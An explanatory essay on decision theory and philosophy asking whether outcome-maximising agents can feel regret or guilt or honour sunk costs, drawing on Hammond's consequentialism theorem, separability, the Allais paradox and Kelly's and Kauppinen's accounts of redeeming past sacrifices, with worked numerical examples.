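# Regret, Guilt and Sunk Costs in Outcome-Maximising Agents

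## What it means for an agent to maximise outcomes, and what regret, guilt and sunk costs are

An outcome-maximising agent ranks its options by how good their results are and always picks the best one. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose well when results are uncertain, and many economists and philosophers use it as a standard of rational choice. No choice can improve what has already happened, so such an agent may seem to have little reason for regret or guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* opens by comparing worry about the past to crying over spilled milk. Yet people who otherwise weigh results carefully regret their choices, feel guilty about harm they caused, and sit through bad films because they paid for the ticket. Whether an agent could do any of this and still count as a maximiser depends largely on how the terms are defined.

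### Utility, probability and decision trees

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent ranks higher. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* summarises the orthodox theory as the rule that an agent should prefer the option with the greatest expected value, where "value" means value according to that agent. An agent that follows this rule therefore need not be selfish or moral.

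Suppose a woman can buy a non-refundable $100 opera ticket two weeks ahead, without knowing whether she will be in the mood to go on the night. If she buys it and is in the mood, the evening has a utility of 100. If she buys it and is not in the mood, she can stay at home $100 poorer (utility 20) or go anyway (utility 10). If she doesn't buy it, she spends a quiet evening at home and keeps the $100, which has a utility of 50 whatever her mood. She puts the chance of being in the mood at 60%. Buying then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68, against 50 for not buying, so she buys the ticket.

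A decision tree is a diagram of successive choices and chance events, ending in outcomes. *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, by the economist Peter Hammond (1992), builds these trees from decision nodes, where the agent chooses, chance nodes, where probabilities govern what comes next, and terminal nodes, which each have a consequence. The opera tree starts with a decision (buy or not). Buying leads to a chance node (her mood), then another decision (go or stay). She works out what buying is worth by starting from the terminal nodes. If she isn't in the mood, staying is worth 20 and going is worth 10, so that branch is worth 20.

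The utility function of an outcome-maximising agent is fixed, which means that its ranking of outcomes stays the same while its beliefs change. Hammond, in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, describes the standard picture: the agent revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule, the usual formula for updating on new evidence, and goes on maximising the expected value of its utility function. If the woman learns before buying that she faces an exhausting week, and lowers the chance of being in the mood to 30%, the expected utility of buying falls to 44 and she keeps her money. Her ranking of the outcomes has not moved at all. (The break-even point is 37.5%.)

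Her mood on the night does not change the function either, because "at the opera and enjoying it" and "at the opera and bored" are different outcomes, and she had ranked both from the start. The opera case comes from Ryan Doody's *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* (2020). Doody also describes another buyer, who falls outside the definition because the ranking itself reverses. This buyer wants to become a lover of high culture and pays for a ticket to force a reluctant later self to go. When the night arrives, the later self would rather never have bought it.

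### Two meanings of "consequentialism"

Writers on these agents often call them consequentialist, and the word has one meaning in ethics and another in decision theory.

Moral consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its results are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means rightness does not depend on the circumstances, the intrinsic nature of the act, or anything that happened before it. For example, the classic utilitarians, who measured results in pleasure and pain, held that breaking a promise is wrong because of its future effects on other people, not because of the past promise itself.

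Versions of the moral view differ over whether the rightness of an act depends on its actual or expected results, and this matters for guilt. Suppose a doctor gives a patient the drug with the best odds, but the patient dies of a rare reaction, and another drug would have saved him. If rightness depends on actual results, the doctor did wrong, however sound her reasoning. If it depends on expected results, she did right but was unlucky.

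Decision-theoretic consequentialism is a formal condition on choice, with no moral content. It requires choices to depend only on the available consequences, not on the shape of the decision tree. In Hammond's formulation, any two trees with the same feasible set must also have the same choice set. A tree's feasible set contains every probability distribution over consequences that some plan could bring about, and its choice set contains those that the agent's own rule could bring about. For example, if a diner picks soup when the waiter offers soup, fish or pasta together, the diner must also end up with soup when the waiter first asks "soup, or something else?" and lists the rest afterwards.

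Hammond combines this with two conditions. The agent's rule must cover every possible finite tree, and it must give the same choices at a given point whether applied to the whole tree or only to the part still ahead. Any agent that meets all three conditions chooses as if it were following a single complete and consistent ranking. The ranking also satisfies independence: mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, never reverses their order. If, in addition, small changes in probability never make an acceptable choice abruptly unacceptable, the agent maximises expected utility. Hammond thus derives maximisation from conditions on behaviour, whereas older treatments started by assuming a ranking.

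An agent can meet the formal condition without holding the moral view, or the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the absurd theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. An agent could maximise that number in a formally consistent way and hold no moral view. A sincere utilitarian might fail the formal condition by choosing differently when offered the same options in a different order.

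The formal condition also leaves open what counts as a consequence. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* (Perea, 2025) treats this as personal to each agent and gives the example of someone leaving an argument with a friend called Barbara. He wants to slam the door if Barbara would have shouted at him had he stayed, and to leave quietly if she would not have. His preference violates the condition if consequences include only what actually happens, but satisfies it if they also include what Barbara would have done. Hammond accepts that consequentialism becomes a tautology if consequences are defined broadly enough, and that it has content only once someone specifies them. He quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who thought that even a fully broadened version could leave a gap between judging by consequences and a morality of duties that takes consequences into account, but Hammond sees no such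 gap.

An agent that maximises outcomes may still take its past into account. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, a forum post containing an AI-written summary, reportedly approved by Hammond, of his 1988 paper, counts regret and sunk costs, among other things, as consequences of a decision if they ought to affect it. Verbeek's *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes* treats the idea that consequentialism looks forward as a separate assumption from the idea that only what the agent values should determine its choices. An agent could choose only according to what it values and still value something about the past.

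### The rule and the mind that runs it

An expected-utility calculation uses options, probabilities and utilities. Regret and guilt enter the calculation only if the agent foresees a painful feeling and counts it as part of an outcome. A maximiser can still have these feelings, because it is defined only by which options it picks. An agent that always chose the best option would satisfy the definition even if it felt dreadful about its previous choice.

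Hammond notes that Ernst Zermelo's 1913 theory implies that each chess player has an optimal strategy, with a move for every position, though the game is far too complicated for anyone to find it. A description of the correct choices does not explain how a player arrives at them or reacts to losing a queen.

Moral philosophers make a related distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. Ord's thesis (2005) examines how many consequentialists answer the objection that their theory would have people calculating all day. They reply that it requires people to decide in whatever way leads to the best outcome, which may mean not calculating. Ord's later dissertation, *Beyond Action* (2009), extends the consequentialist standard from acts to decision making, motivation and character. On that approach, one can also judge a capacity for guilt by its results. If guilt makes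 a person more careful, it may be worth having even though no single calculation requires it.

### Honouring sunk costs

A sunk cost is one you have incurred and cannot recover. Economics textbooks call it a fallacy to let such costs influence a decision. Doody prefers the philosopher Robert Nozick's neutral phrase, "honouring sunk costs", and gives a counterfactual test for it. You honour sunk costs if you choose one option over another but would have chosen the other if you had not incurred the cost and everything else had been the same.

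To apply the test to the opera case, suppose the woman goes even though she is not in the mood that night. If she would have stayed at home with a ticket she had found in the street, she is honouring sunk costs. With the utilities given earlier, 20 for staying at home and 10 for going, an outcome-maximiser stays at home.

The test requires "everything else the same", and that includes the agent's current options. Doody considers someone who bought a $100 ticket and still wants to go, but who without it would have faced a $1,000 price at the door and stayed at home. The test is not positive for her, even though she would not have gone had she not paid, because this comparison changes the price of getting in as well as the past payment. The proper comparison keeps exactly the options she now has and imagines that the decision begins here. This ties the test to separability, the condition that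 a choice inside a decision tree be the same as if the tree began at that point. Likewise, if unused opera tickets exploded, a reluctant ticket holder would have an excellent reason to go that had nothing to do with the $100.

Guilt makes the test harder to apply. Suppose the woman would feel guilty about wasting a ticket she paid for, but not one she found, and she goes to avoid the guilt. If we compare this with a case where she didn't pay but would still feel guilty, she counts as an ordinary maximiser avoiding an unpleasant evening. If we compare it with a case where she neither paid nor would feel guilty, she counts as honouring sunk costs. Doody grants that it isn't obvious which comparison is right, and the test doesn't specify one, so for some agents the verdict depends on which we choose.

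The test also misses some cases, and Doody offers it only as a sufficient condition. A past payment can influence how someone feels without changing what she does. A ticket holder with a bad cold may feel that she ought to use the ticket because she paid for it, but still stay in bed, so her behaviour wouldn't reveal the payment's influence.

### Regret and guilt

Shortfall regret is the best utility one could have had in the actual circumstances minus the utility one got. The woman who bought a ticket, then no longer felt like going and stayed at home, got 20 and could have had 50, so her shortfall is 30. If she had not bought a ticket and then badly wanted to go, she would have got 50 when she could have had 100, a shortfall of 50. Her shortfall doesn't depend on whether she feels regret or knows the figure.

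Doody calls ending up with a positive shortfall "diachronic misfortune". You suffer it when your choices lead to an outcome that is worse, by your own standards, than one you could have reached by choosing differently. He stresses that even a perfectly rational person can suffer it, because a good bet can lose. He attributes it to lost bets or to preferences that changed along the way. The preferences of an agent with a fixed utility function don't change, so if it always maximises, it can suffer diachronic misfortune only by losing bets.

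People also regret plain mistakes, which Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, distinguishes from bad luck. In an example he takes from the statistician Leonard Savage, a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the extra seems trifling next to the price of the car. If he already owned the car, he would certainly not pay that much for a radio. He could have seen his error before paying, whereas the woman with the ticket had no error to see. Some economic models also include psychological regret in the description of an outcome, as one more thing for the agent to like or dislike, but Hammond sets this kind aside.

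Felt regret is the painful wish that one had chosen differently or that things had gone otherwise. It usually comes with a thought, roughly "it would have been better if I had done the other thing", but Morton (2017), in *Cousins of Regret*, argues that the thought and the emotion can each occur without the other. A calculating psychopath may realise that he should not have done something and feel nothing about it. A person can also go on regretting a choice that she knows on reflection was right, much as someone can fear a tiny spider that she knows to be harmless. On Morton's account, the psychopath lacks a pressure on thought and action. A regretful person feels some push to act differently in similar circumstances, even if she resists it.

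Guilt is a painful emotion of self-blame, and its usual content is that one has done wrong. Morton distinguishes it from similar emotions by whose point of view the person imagines. In regret, the person imagines a knowledgeable judge who prefers another action, for moral or merely practical reasons. In guilt, they imagine an authority who condemns them for what they did. In remorse they take the victim's side, and in shame they imagine an onlooker who finds the act less than admirable. Morton doubts that these divisions are very fundamental, and ordinary speech is certainly looser. But the difference in content between regret and guilt matters here, because the woman at home with her unused ticket may wish she had kept the $100, yet it is hard to see what wrong she would be accusing herself of.

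People can also feel guilt when there is no shortfall. Someone who chooses the less harmful of two terrible options has done the best thing available but may still feel awful about it. Philosophers call this lingering feeling "moral residue", and Bernard Williams used "agent-regret" for the regret people feel about what they themselves did, even when they were not at fault.

### Four questions in one

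Asking whether an outcome-maximising agent can have regrets therefore runs together four questions, and the answers need not agree.

To regret a past choice, an agent must be able to represent that it turned out badly. The woman has to remember that she could have kept her money and work out how the evening would have gone if she had. An agent that only compares the options ahead of it might keep no record of the options it passed up.

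The agent can evaluate her past choice as bad because her utility function still assigns a value to the evening at home with $100 in her pocket, even though that evening is now out of reach. She can therefore compare 50 with 20. Guilt would also need a standard of wrongdoing, which a ranking of outcomes does not obviously supply.

Morton's psychopath can represent and evaluate things perfectly well but feels nothing. We cannot tell from arithmetic alone whether a given maximiser is like him or does feel something.

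A bad result can change what the agent does next in more than one way. The woman might decide that she is worse at predicting her moods than she thought and put the chance at 40% next time, which is ordinary learning from evidence. Or she might go to the opera because she has paid for it. The past changes her behaviour in both cases, but only the second seems at first to depart from maximising.

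## Why past costs cancel out of the calculation

The case against going to the opera merely because one has paid for the ticket rests, in its simplest form, on one line of algebra. Suppose an agent values a whole course of events by adding a number for what has already happened to a number for what comes next:

U(history) = g(past) + w(future)

The agent can't change the past, so g(past) appears in the total for every option. To compare option A with option B, the agent subtracts g(past) + w(B) from g(past) + w(A), which leaves w(A) − w(B). The better option is therefore the one with the better future, however good or bad the past was. The same holds when the futures are uncertain, because the agent averages w over the possibilities for each option and adds the same g(past) to each average.

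Consider a man who has spent 60 on restoring an old boat, in thousands of dollars. The finished boat will be worth 40 to him and the unfinished hull is worth nothing. (Count each thousand dollars as one unit of utility.) If finishing costs another 50, he ends up at −60 − 50 + 40 = −70. Stopping leaves him at −60, so he should stop. If finishing costs only another 30, he ends up at −50 and should finish, even though he will have paid 90 for a boat worth 40. Changing the amount he has already spent changes every total but never the gap between them:

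| Already spent | Stop | Finish for 50 more | Finish for 30 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| 60 | −60 | −70 | −50 |
| 200 | −200 | −210 | −190 |

Finishing the boat is now the man's best option, even though finishing a project that loses money overall can feel like a mistake. If he had known at the outset that the boat would cost 90, he would never have started, because not starting was worth 0 and starting was worth −50. But he can no longer get 0. The best he can do now is −50, and walking away would leave him with a bigger loss.

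Economists reach the same rule through opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative you give up by doing something. Wicksteed, who explained marginal economics to general readers in *The Common Sense of Political Economy* (1910), held that the cost of producing one thing is "the marginal value of another thing" (quoted in *L.S.E. Essays on Cost*), roughly what a little more of the other thing would have been worth. Steele (1996) derives the doctrine of sunk costs from this idea. If the cost of an action is what you give up by taking it, only costs you can still avoid should count, and those all lie in the future.

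The 60 is gone whether or not the man finishes the boat, so it is not a cost of finishing. But suppose a neighbour offers him 5 for the unfinished hull. He would give up that 5 by finishing, so it is a cost of finishing, even though no money leaves his account. If the remaining work costs 38, he should sell, because selling leaves him at −55 and finishing leaves him at −58. Without the neighbour's offer he should finish, because stopping would leave him at −60.

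### Separability, a weaker condition than addition

The argument does not need utility to be a sum of past and future. Suppose an illness has halved the man's enjoyment of everything, so that futures he would once have rated at 40 and 30 now rate only 20 and 15. His past affects how good each future is, but it doesn't affect which is better. The past drops out of the choice whenever utility has the form

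U(history) = a(past) + b(past) × w(future), with b(past) greater than zero.

Adding the same amount to every option, or multiplying every option by the same positive number, never changes which has the highest expected utility.

An agent with such a utility function satisfies separability, so it can ignore the part of the decision tree it has passed and the branches it did not take, and choose based only on what remains. A history-based utility function that gave a bonus for completing one's own projects would violate separability, because finishing the boat would be worth more to the man who started it than to someone who found it half built.

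Separability also saves effort. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2026) describes a procedure for agents that cannot analyse a whole decision tree. After each decision, the agent reduces its tree to the part still ahead, enriches its model of that part, and makes the best choice it can find there. Discarding possibilities that can no longer occur, such as openings a chess player passed over earlier in the game, typically frees capacity to analyse the rest more closely.

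The algebra assumes that each outcome has one fixed utility. Perea examines this assumption for dynamic games, in which players may have to move after they or others have already moved. Game theorists usually assign utilities to the ends of the game tree. Each end represents the entire sequence of moves that led to it, so its utility can already reflect whatever a player spent along the way.

Perea compares two conditions on a player's preferences. The weaker condition requires a player's ranking of two strategies to depend only on the probabilities that each gives to the consequences. The stronger condition requires the ranking to be based on a utility function on consequences. The stronger condition implies the weaker, but Perea constructs a three-player game, with imperfectly observed moves, in which one player satisfies only the weaker. For this player, the strength of the preference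 for x over y plus that for y over z can differ from the strength of the preference for x over z, so no single set of numbers fits all these strengths.

The two conditions coincide if every player sees all earlier moves, provided the preferences have an expected-utility representation and no strategy is weakly dominated, meaning never better than another and sometimes worse. They would therefore seem to coincide for a lone agent that observes everything in its decision tree.

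### Hammond's theorem

Hammond's 1988 theorem assumes separability. It also assumes that the agent's rule covers every finite decision tree and that the tree's shape makes no difference. The abstract on the University of Warwick's page for *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism* describes separability as requiring behaviour to be "consistent in subtrees".

Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, show how independence follows from these premises. Suppose a woman prefers $40 for certain to a coin flip for $100, but has only a 10% chance of reaching that choice and otherwise gets nothing. Consistency in subtrees requires her to take the $40 if she reaches the choice, because the remaining tree is the same as before. From the start, then, she has a 10% chance of $40, when she could have had a 5% chance of $100.

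Finally, she chooses between those two lotteries directly, with no chance event beforehand. The available consequences are the same as in the previous tree, and the tree's shape must not affect her choice, so she must choose the 10% chance of $40. Mixing both of her original options with the same chance of nothing has not changed which one she prefers, as independence requires. The argument works for any prizes and any odds.

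These premises do not yet guarantee a utility function. Someone might always prefer the lower risk of death and consider money only to break ties. He would prefer $100 to $1, but he would prefer a certain $1 to any gamble between $100 and death, however small the risk of death. His preference flips when that risk reaches zero. A continuity condition excludes such jumps. Without it, as Hammond notes, an agent could have such preferences and fail to maximise expected utility.

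With the added assumption of continuity, the agent's utility function is fixed except for its zero point and its unit. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* compares this to the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Adding g(past) to every utility only moves the zero point, and multiplying by b(past) only changes the unit. Neither affects the choice, so past costs cancel.

Consistency in subtrees, one of the theorem's premises, is already a form of separability, so the theorem is not an independent proof that sunk costs are irrelevant. The man with the boat could also satisfy every premise and still care about the 60 for its own sake. "A finished boat after spending 60" and "a finished boat received as a gift" would then be different consequences, and he could rank them differently.

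In the discussion under *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, Anthony DiGiovanni objects that an agent whose choices fit a complete ranking need not use one to decide. Vasco Grilo, who posted the summary, agrees and adds that an agent that picks arbitrarily between two options it finds impossible to compare would look the same as one that finds them equally good.

### Risks already borne

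Critics of the theorem have mostly attacked the idea that an agent should treat the remaining decision tree as a fresh problem. Their standard example is the Allais paradox, a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the first, many people choose a certain $1 million over a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, most people choose a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million.

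*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) presents a version, adapted from the economist Mark Machina, in which a lottery with 100 tickets settles the result in stages. On tickets 1 to 89, the agent has no choice to make and gets $1 million in the first problem and nothing in the second. On tickets 90 to 100, she chooses between $1 million and a gamble that pays $5 million on ten of those eleven tickets and nothing on the other. This choice is the same in both problems, so an agent who treats it as a fresh problem must choose the same way both times and cannot end up with the popular pair of answers.

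An outcome-maximising agent chooses the same way both times. Before the draw, the expected utility of its plan is 0.89 × u(x) + 0.11 × V, where x is the prize on tickets 1 to 89 and V is the expected utility of whatever it would choose if one of the other tickets came up. The first term is the same whichever option the agent plans to take, so it cancels, just as the 60 spent on the boat did.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, objected that people with the popular preferences reject this very separation, so one cannot assume it in an argument against them. In a phrase that Gul and Lantto quote, a risk that someone has borne without its coming about is gone "in the sense of having been consumed", which is different from being irrelevant. An agent who has just escaped an 89% chance of nothing may then have a reason to choose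 differently from one who has just passed an 89% chance of a million. If she lets the escaped risk count, she can carry out in both problems the plan she preferred at the start. (Gul and Lantto think that Machina's example of a mother with a prize she cannot divide turns on fairness.)

Edward McClennen also rejects separability. His chapter *Consequentialist constructions* (1990) argues that Hammond's single principle closely parallels a framework of four conditions, including separability and a requirement to choose within a decision tree as one would if settling on a whole plan at the start. McClennen keeps the planning requirement and lets an agent carry out its plan even where it would choose differently if starting afresh. He calls this resolute choice. Hammond considers only what the agent does at each point, without reference to earlier intentions, so a plan can never conflict with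 behaviour. This makes the agent consistent by construction, but someone who thinks that plans carry weight is unlikely to accept leaving them out.

*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* argues that Hammond's argument relies on two incompatible ideas of what the agent is trying to achieve. Suppose an agent, Frieda, has the popular preferences at the start, but would take the certain million if she reached the later choice. If her aim is to get the best of the prospects still open to her, she is right to take the million, and it doesn't matter that she has departed from her original plan. If her aim is to have faced the best prospect at the start, she should follow the plan, and then she has no reason to treat the later choice as a fresh problem. Neither aim gives her a reason to meet both of Hammond's requirements.

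A more practical criticism is that Frieda would pay at the start to bind herself to her plan, and so incur a sure loss. The same paper replies that if only outcomes matter to her, she could stick to the plan without paying. I think this leaves the burden of proof on anyone who thinks sticking to a plan is impossible or irrational.

Gul and Lantto look for a middle position. They agree with Machina that a risk the agent has escaped may matter if it has changed the agent's opportunities, for better or worse. But suppose an option was among the best at the start, is still available, and competes only with options that were also available at the start. The agent then has nothing to be disappointed or elated about, so choosing it should still be acceptable. Gul and Lantto prove that this weaker requirement is equivalent to betweenness for agents who have continuous preferences and always favour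 better odds of better prizes. Betweenness means that someone indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. Every expected-utility maximiser has this property, and so do some agents who violate independence.

Rejecting Hammond's premises does not by itself make sunk costs a good reason to continue. In a comment on Crooked Timber's *Sunk Costs* (2004), the philosopher Brian Weatherson distinguishes choosing a course of action and sticking to it from using sunk costs to decide what to do later. He writes that many opponents of decision-theoretic consequentialism sometimes recommend sticking to a chosen course, but few recommend deciding by sunk costs. Frieda might plan to gamble after escaping a risk, but the man with the boat might equally plan to stop once his costs pass a limit.

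### What the past can still change

An agent that satisfies separability still has to know its past, because past events are evidence about the future. Suppose the man expected each half of the restoration to cost 15. The total of 30 was less than the boat's value of 40, so he started, but the first half cost 60. If he thinks the overrun was bad luck and still expects the second half to cost 15, he should finish. He should also finish if he now expects it to cost 30, twice the estimate. But if he expects it to cost 60, as the first half did, he should stop.

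The 60 matters here as evidence about the remaining work. A neighbour who watched the restoration and was then given the hull would have the same evidence and should make the same decision, despite having spent nothing. In this example the evidence also counts against continuing, whereas someone honouring sunk costs would treat the large bill as a reason to continue.

Past spending also changes what an agent has now. The man may need only 30 more to finish because his earlier work left him with a sound hull, and he may have less money to risk elsewhere. How having less money affects his later gambles depends on the shape of his utility function. Suppose an agent's utility is the natural logarithm of its wealth, so each extra dollar adds less utility the richer the agent is. Someone offers it an even chance of winning 50 or losing 30.

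At a wealth of 100, the gamble leads to 150 or 70. Its expected utility is ½ ln 150 + ½ ln 70, or about 4.63, compared with ln 100, or about 4.61, for refusing, so the agent accepts. If it has first lost 60, its wealth is 40 and the same gamble leads to 90 or 10. The expected utility is now about 3.40, compared with 3.69 for refusing, so it refuses. The gamble still gains 10 on average, but a loss of 30 lowers utility far more when it takes three quarters of what the agent has. The agent is indifferent between accepting and refusing at a wealth of 75.

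The earlier loss changed the agent's choice only by changing the outcomes now available. With the same utility function, an agent that had always had 40 would also refuse, and one that had lost 60 from a fortune of 200 would accept. Doody's test for honouring sunk costs is to remove the past loss while keeping the present options fixed, including the final wealth each could lead to. The agent's choice stays the same, so the test gives no sign of sunk-cost reasoning.

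Some fixed utility functions produce no wealth effect. If utility is −e^(−wealth/100), losing 60 multiplies the utility of every final outcome by the same positive number, e^0.6, so this agent accepts the gamble whether its wealth is 100, 40 or any other amount.

Past losses could affect the choices of an agent whose utility curve shifted with its customary wealth. Gul and Lantto discuss Harry Markowitz's hypothesis that a person's utility curve always has an inflection point at their customary level of wealth. Someone who had fallen from 100 to 40 but still regarded 100 as normal could then choose differently from someone who had always lived on 40, even if both had the same options and beliefs. Gul and Lantto let the starting position matter only where it affects which final levels of wealth the agent can reach. The logarithmic agent meets that restriction because losing money moves it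 to a different point on the same curve.

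## Preferences about the past that make sunk costs count

The man restoring the boat can ignore the 60 he has spent only if his past does not change how he ranks his options. His past can change that ranking if he has a history-based utility function, which ranks whole courses of events, including the past. The function stays fixed, but the best next step depends on what has already happened.

Doody's opera case needs only one extra number to work this way. Suppose that, on a night when the woman is not in the mood, staying at home is worth 10 to her and going is worth 6. Suppose she also puts a value of 5 on not having wasted a ticket that she chose to buy. (These figures are illustrative and leave out the price, which she has lost whatever she does.) Her utility function then has an extra term:

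U(history) = g(past) + w(future) + m(past, future)

The term g cancels as before. But m is 5 if she bought the ticket and uses it, and 0 otherwise, so it adds only to the total for going.

| How she got the ticket | Stay at home | Go | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought it | 10 | 6 + 5 = 11 | Go |
| Found it | 10 | 6 | Stay |
| Got it by accident, at a cost of $100 | 10 | 6 | Stay |

The accident case is adapted from Doody. Someone with no interest in the opera goes to the ticket booth to change a $1,000 bill. The tickets look like $100 bills, and the absent-minded clerk hands over nine bills and one ticket. This person has lost as much as the buyer, but Doody would feel no pull to go in that situation, so losing money is not enough to produce the pull. In the table, m depends on the decision to buy.

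The buyer honours sunk costs by Doody's test, and she violates separability. But she still maximises correctly, because she chooses 11 over 10. She also keeps to her earlier plans. Her function ranked the same complete histories when she was at the booth, so she could foresee that she would go. Doody writes in a related paper that choosing what is best by everything a person cares about now can look from outside like obeying a rule that binds them over time.

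If every ticket adds a flat 5, a $10 ticket affects her choice as much as a $100 one. If she instead counts one unit for every $20 she paid, a $100 ticket still adds 5 and she goes to the opera, but a $60 ticket adds only 3, and she stays at home because the opera's total of 9 is less than the 10 for staying in. This version matches the textbook description better because the effect grows with the cost.

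### Outcomes that include how they came about

The mother in Machina's example has the same kind of preference, with no money involved. She has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. If an outcome specifies only who gets the treat, she cannot be maximising expected utility. If each outcome has a utility of 10, an even chance of the two also has an expected utility of 10, so the toss is no better than choosing a child herself.

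In Machina's example against expected utility theory, a mother has one treat to give to either Abigail or Benjamin, and she prefers a fair coin toss to picking one of them herself. She tosses, and Abigail wins. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and asks for another. She refuses because he has had his chance. A defender of the theory can account for her refusal by counting the toss as part of the outcome. Suppose the treat is worth 12 if a fair toss decides who gets it and 10 if the mother just picks someone. After the toss, giving Abigail the treat is worth 12, and overriding the result would be worth less.

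The mother has to remember that she has tossed the coin. If she treated each moment as a fresh problem, she would compare giving Abigail the treat, worth 10, with tossing the coin, worth 12, and she would toss again. She would do the same after every toss, so neither child would ever get the treat.

The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes between culmination outcomes and comprehensive outcomes. A culmination outcome is the end result alone, such as Abigail having the treat. A comprehensive outcome also includes the process that led there, such as who chose what. In one of Sen's examples, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led him to the most comfortable chair, but he won't rush to take it himself. The culmination outcome is the same either way, but he ranks the two comprehensive outcomes differently. Similarly, the opera buyer ranks an evening at the opera on a ticket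 she bought differently from the same evening on a ticket she found.

### Redeeming what people have already given

Nothing so far explains the extra 5. Philosophers who defend such preferences have tried to say what could be worth caring about in the past, and much of the discussion goes back to Kelly's *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004). Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes a passage in which Kelly considers people who have made sacrifices for some valuable goal and can no longer finish the work themselves. Someone else may be able to finish it, and so decide whether those efforts were in vain. Kelly describes finishing the work as redeeming those efforts.

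For example, a botanist dies after describing most of the plants on an island. Her colleague can complete the catalogue or begin a slightly more useful one elsewhere. Suppose the new catalogue is worth 10 and completing the old one is worth 9. If the colleague also places a value of more than 1 on redeeming the botanist's work, completing the old catalogue is the better choice.

Kelly imagines an agent who already knows exactly what each option will lead to, so it doesn't need past costs as evidence. The blog post *sunk cost fallacy* (2020) explains that this agent may still need to know about past sacrifices, because they determine which of its options would redeem anything. One reason Kelly gives for preferring to redeem past sacrifices is respect for other people and their projects. He also holds that no particular preference is irrational in itself, and sees no reason to make an exception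 for this one.

The hard case is a failing war that people want to continue so that the dead will not have died in vain. According to the same post, Kelly answers that someone may well object to sacrificing many future lives to redeem past ones. But that objection is about how much redemption is worth compared with lives, not whether the past should count at all.

This answers the charge of fallacy, but it also means that some maximisers will behave alarmingly. Suppose a campaign costs 10 and has a 20% chance of a victory worth 40. Its expected value is 8 − 10 = −2, so it isn't worth starting. Now suppose each unit of earlier loss adds half a unit to the value of victory, because victory would redeem it. After losses of 20 the campaign breaks even, and after losses of 60 it is worth 0.2 × 70 − 10 = 4. A ruler who began the war with false hopes will have a stronger reason to continue after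 every defeat. The arithmetic is correct, so if the ruler is making a mistake, it is in how much he values redemption.

Kauppinen (2020), in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, is more selective about which past investments should count. He asks when your own past can matter to your self-interest, and he defines a past investment as a sunk cost if nothing you do, now or later, can noticeably change its value for you. He considers it irrational to give weight to sunk costs, but some past investments are not sunk in this sense, because later events can change what they amounted to. He borrows the philosopher Arthur Danto's example that nobody in 1618, however well informed, could have known that the Thirty Years War had begun. Later events made that description true without causing anything in 1618.

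Kauppinen's main case is Jerry, a lawyer who recovered from addiction in his twenties. Jerry can work with immigrants or with young people who have drug problems. He would do equally well, be equally happy and help others equally in either job. But if he works with the young people, he will use what his worst years taught him, and Kauppinen thinks this makes his past better for him. To rule out anticipated feelings as the explanation, Kauppinen imagines that either job comes with a pill that erases the relevant memories.

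Kauppinen supports this verdict with two principles. The first is that it is good for people, as agents who pursue long-term aims, when their efforts help achieve those aims. The second is that success and failure matter more to someone who has put in more effort and skill. For example, Ellie plans an expedition to find a dinosaur skeleton, raises the money and digs for two weeks, while Florence spends two weeks in a bar and a stray dog brings her the bones one by one. Finding the skeleton does more for Ellie's life than for Florence's, and failing to find it would have been worse for Ellie than for Florence.

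Buying a ticket involves hardly any effort or aim, so Kauppinen agrees with the economists about tickets. If you paid $120 to see one band and someone gives you a ticket for a band you like better on the same night, you should see the second band. He would presumably also say that the opera buyer should stay at home.

A later success doesn't automatically redeem an earlier loss, even if the loss helped to cause it. Liu's *Prudential Redemption and Its Significance* (2024) describes Ayumi, who leaves her family to write songs in Los Angeles, never succeeds, and meets a loving partner in the café where she works to pay the rent. Her sacrifice for music led to the relationship, but the relationship doesn't seem to redeem it. Ding, by contrast, learns from his divorce that he handles conflict badly, and this lesson later makes his career a success.

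Liu's account requires something in the person that connects the two events. It must refer to what caused the earlier event or made it bad, and it must be necessary for the later good or part of what makes it good. Ding's lesson meets both conditions, but Ayumi's job in the café does not. An agent that valued redemption in Liu's sense would need a detailed record of its past, not just the total it had spent.

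People can also invent a use for their past. Marginal Revolution reports Gilbert Harman's observation that we often adopt new ends so that our earlier efforts can count as a means to them. Kauppinen approves of this, since Jerry's original project was only to get drunk. An agent with a fixed utility function can't acquire new ultimate ends. But its function could, from the start, assign value to putting past experience to good use, and the agent could then discover new ways to do so.

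In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that people whose values change over their lives choose by a weighted average of their past, present and future values. Past values get some weight because the present self benefits from sacrifices that earlier selves made. A former monk might then give some weight to the devotion he no longer feels. But his average changes as new values are added, so he doesn't meet the definition of an outcome-maximising agent unless he is described by a larger function that covers all those changes.

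### Making a past choice look right

Doody doubts that redemption explains the ordinary opera case. A woman who bought a ticket betting that she'd be in the mood to go never aimed to attend regardless, so it's unclear what going would redeem. He doesn't think avoiding waste explains it either. If someone rents an expensive raincoat for a camping trip and the sky stays clear, leaving it in the bag wastes the rental, but nobody feels any pressure to wear it in the sunshine.

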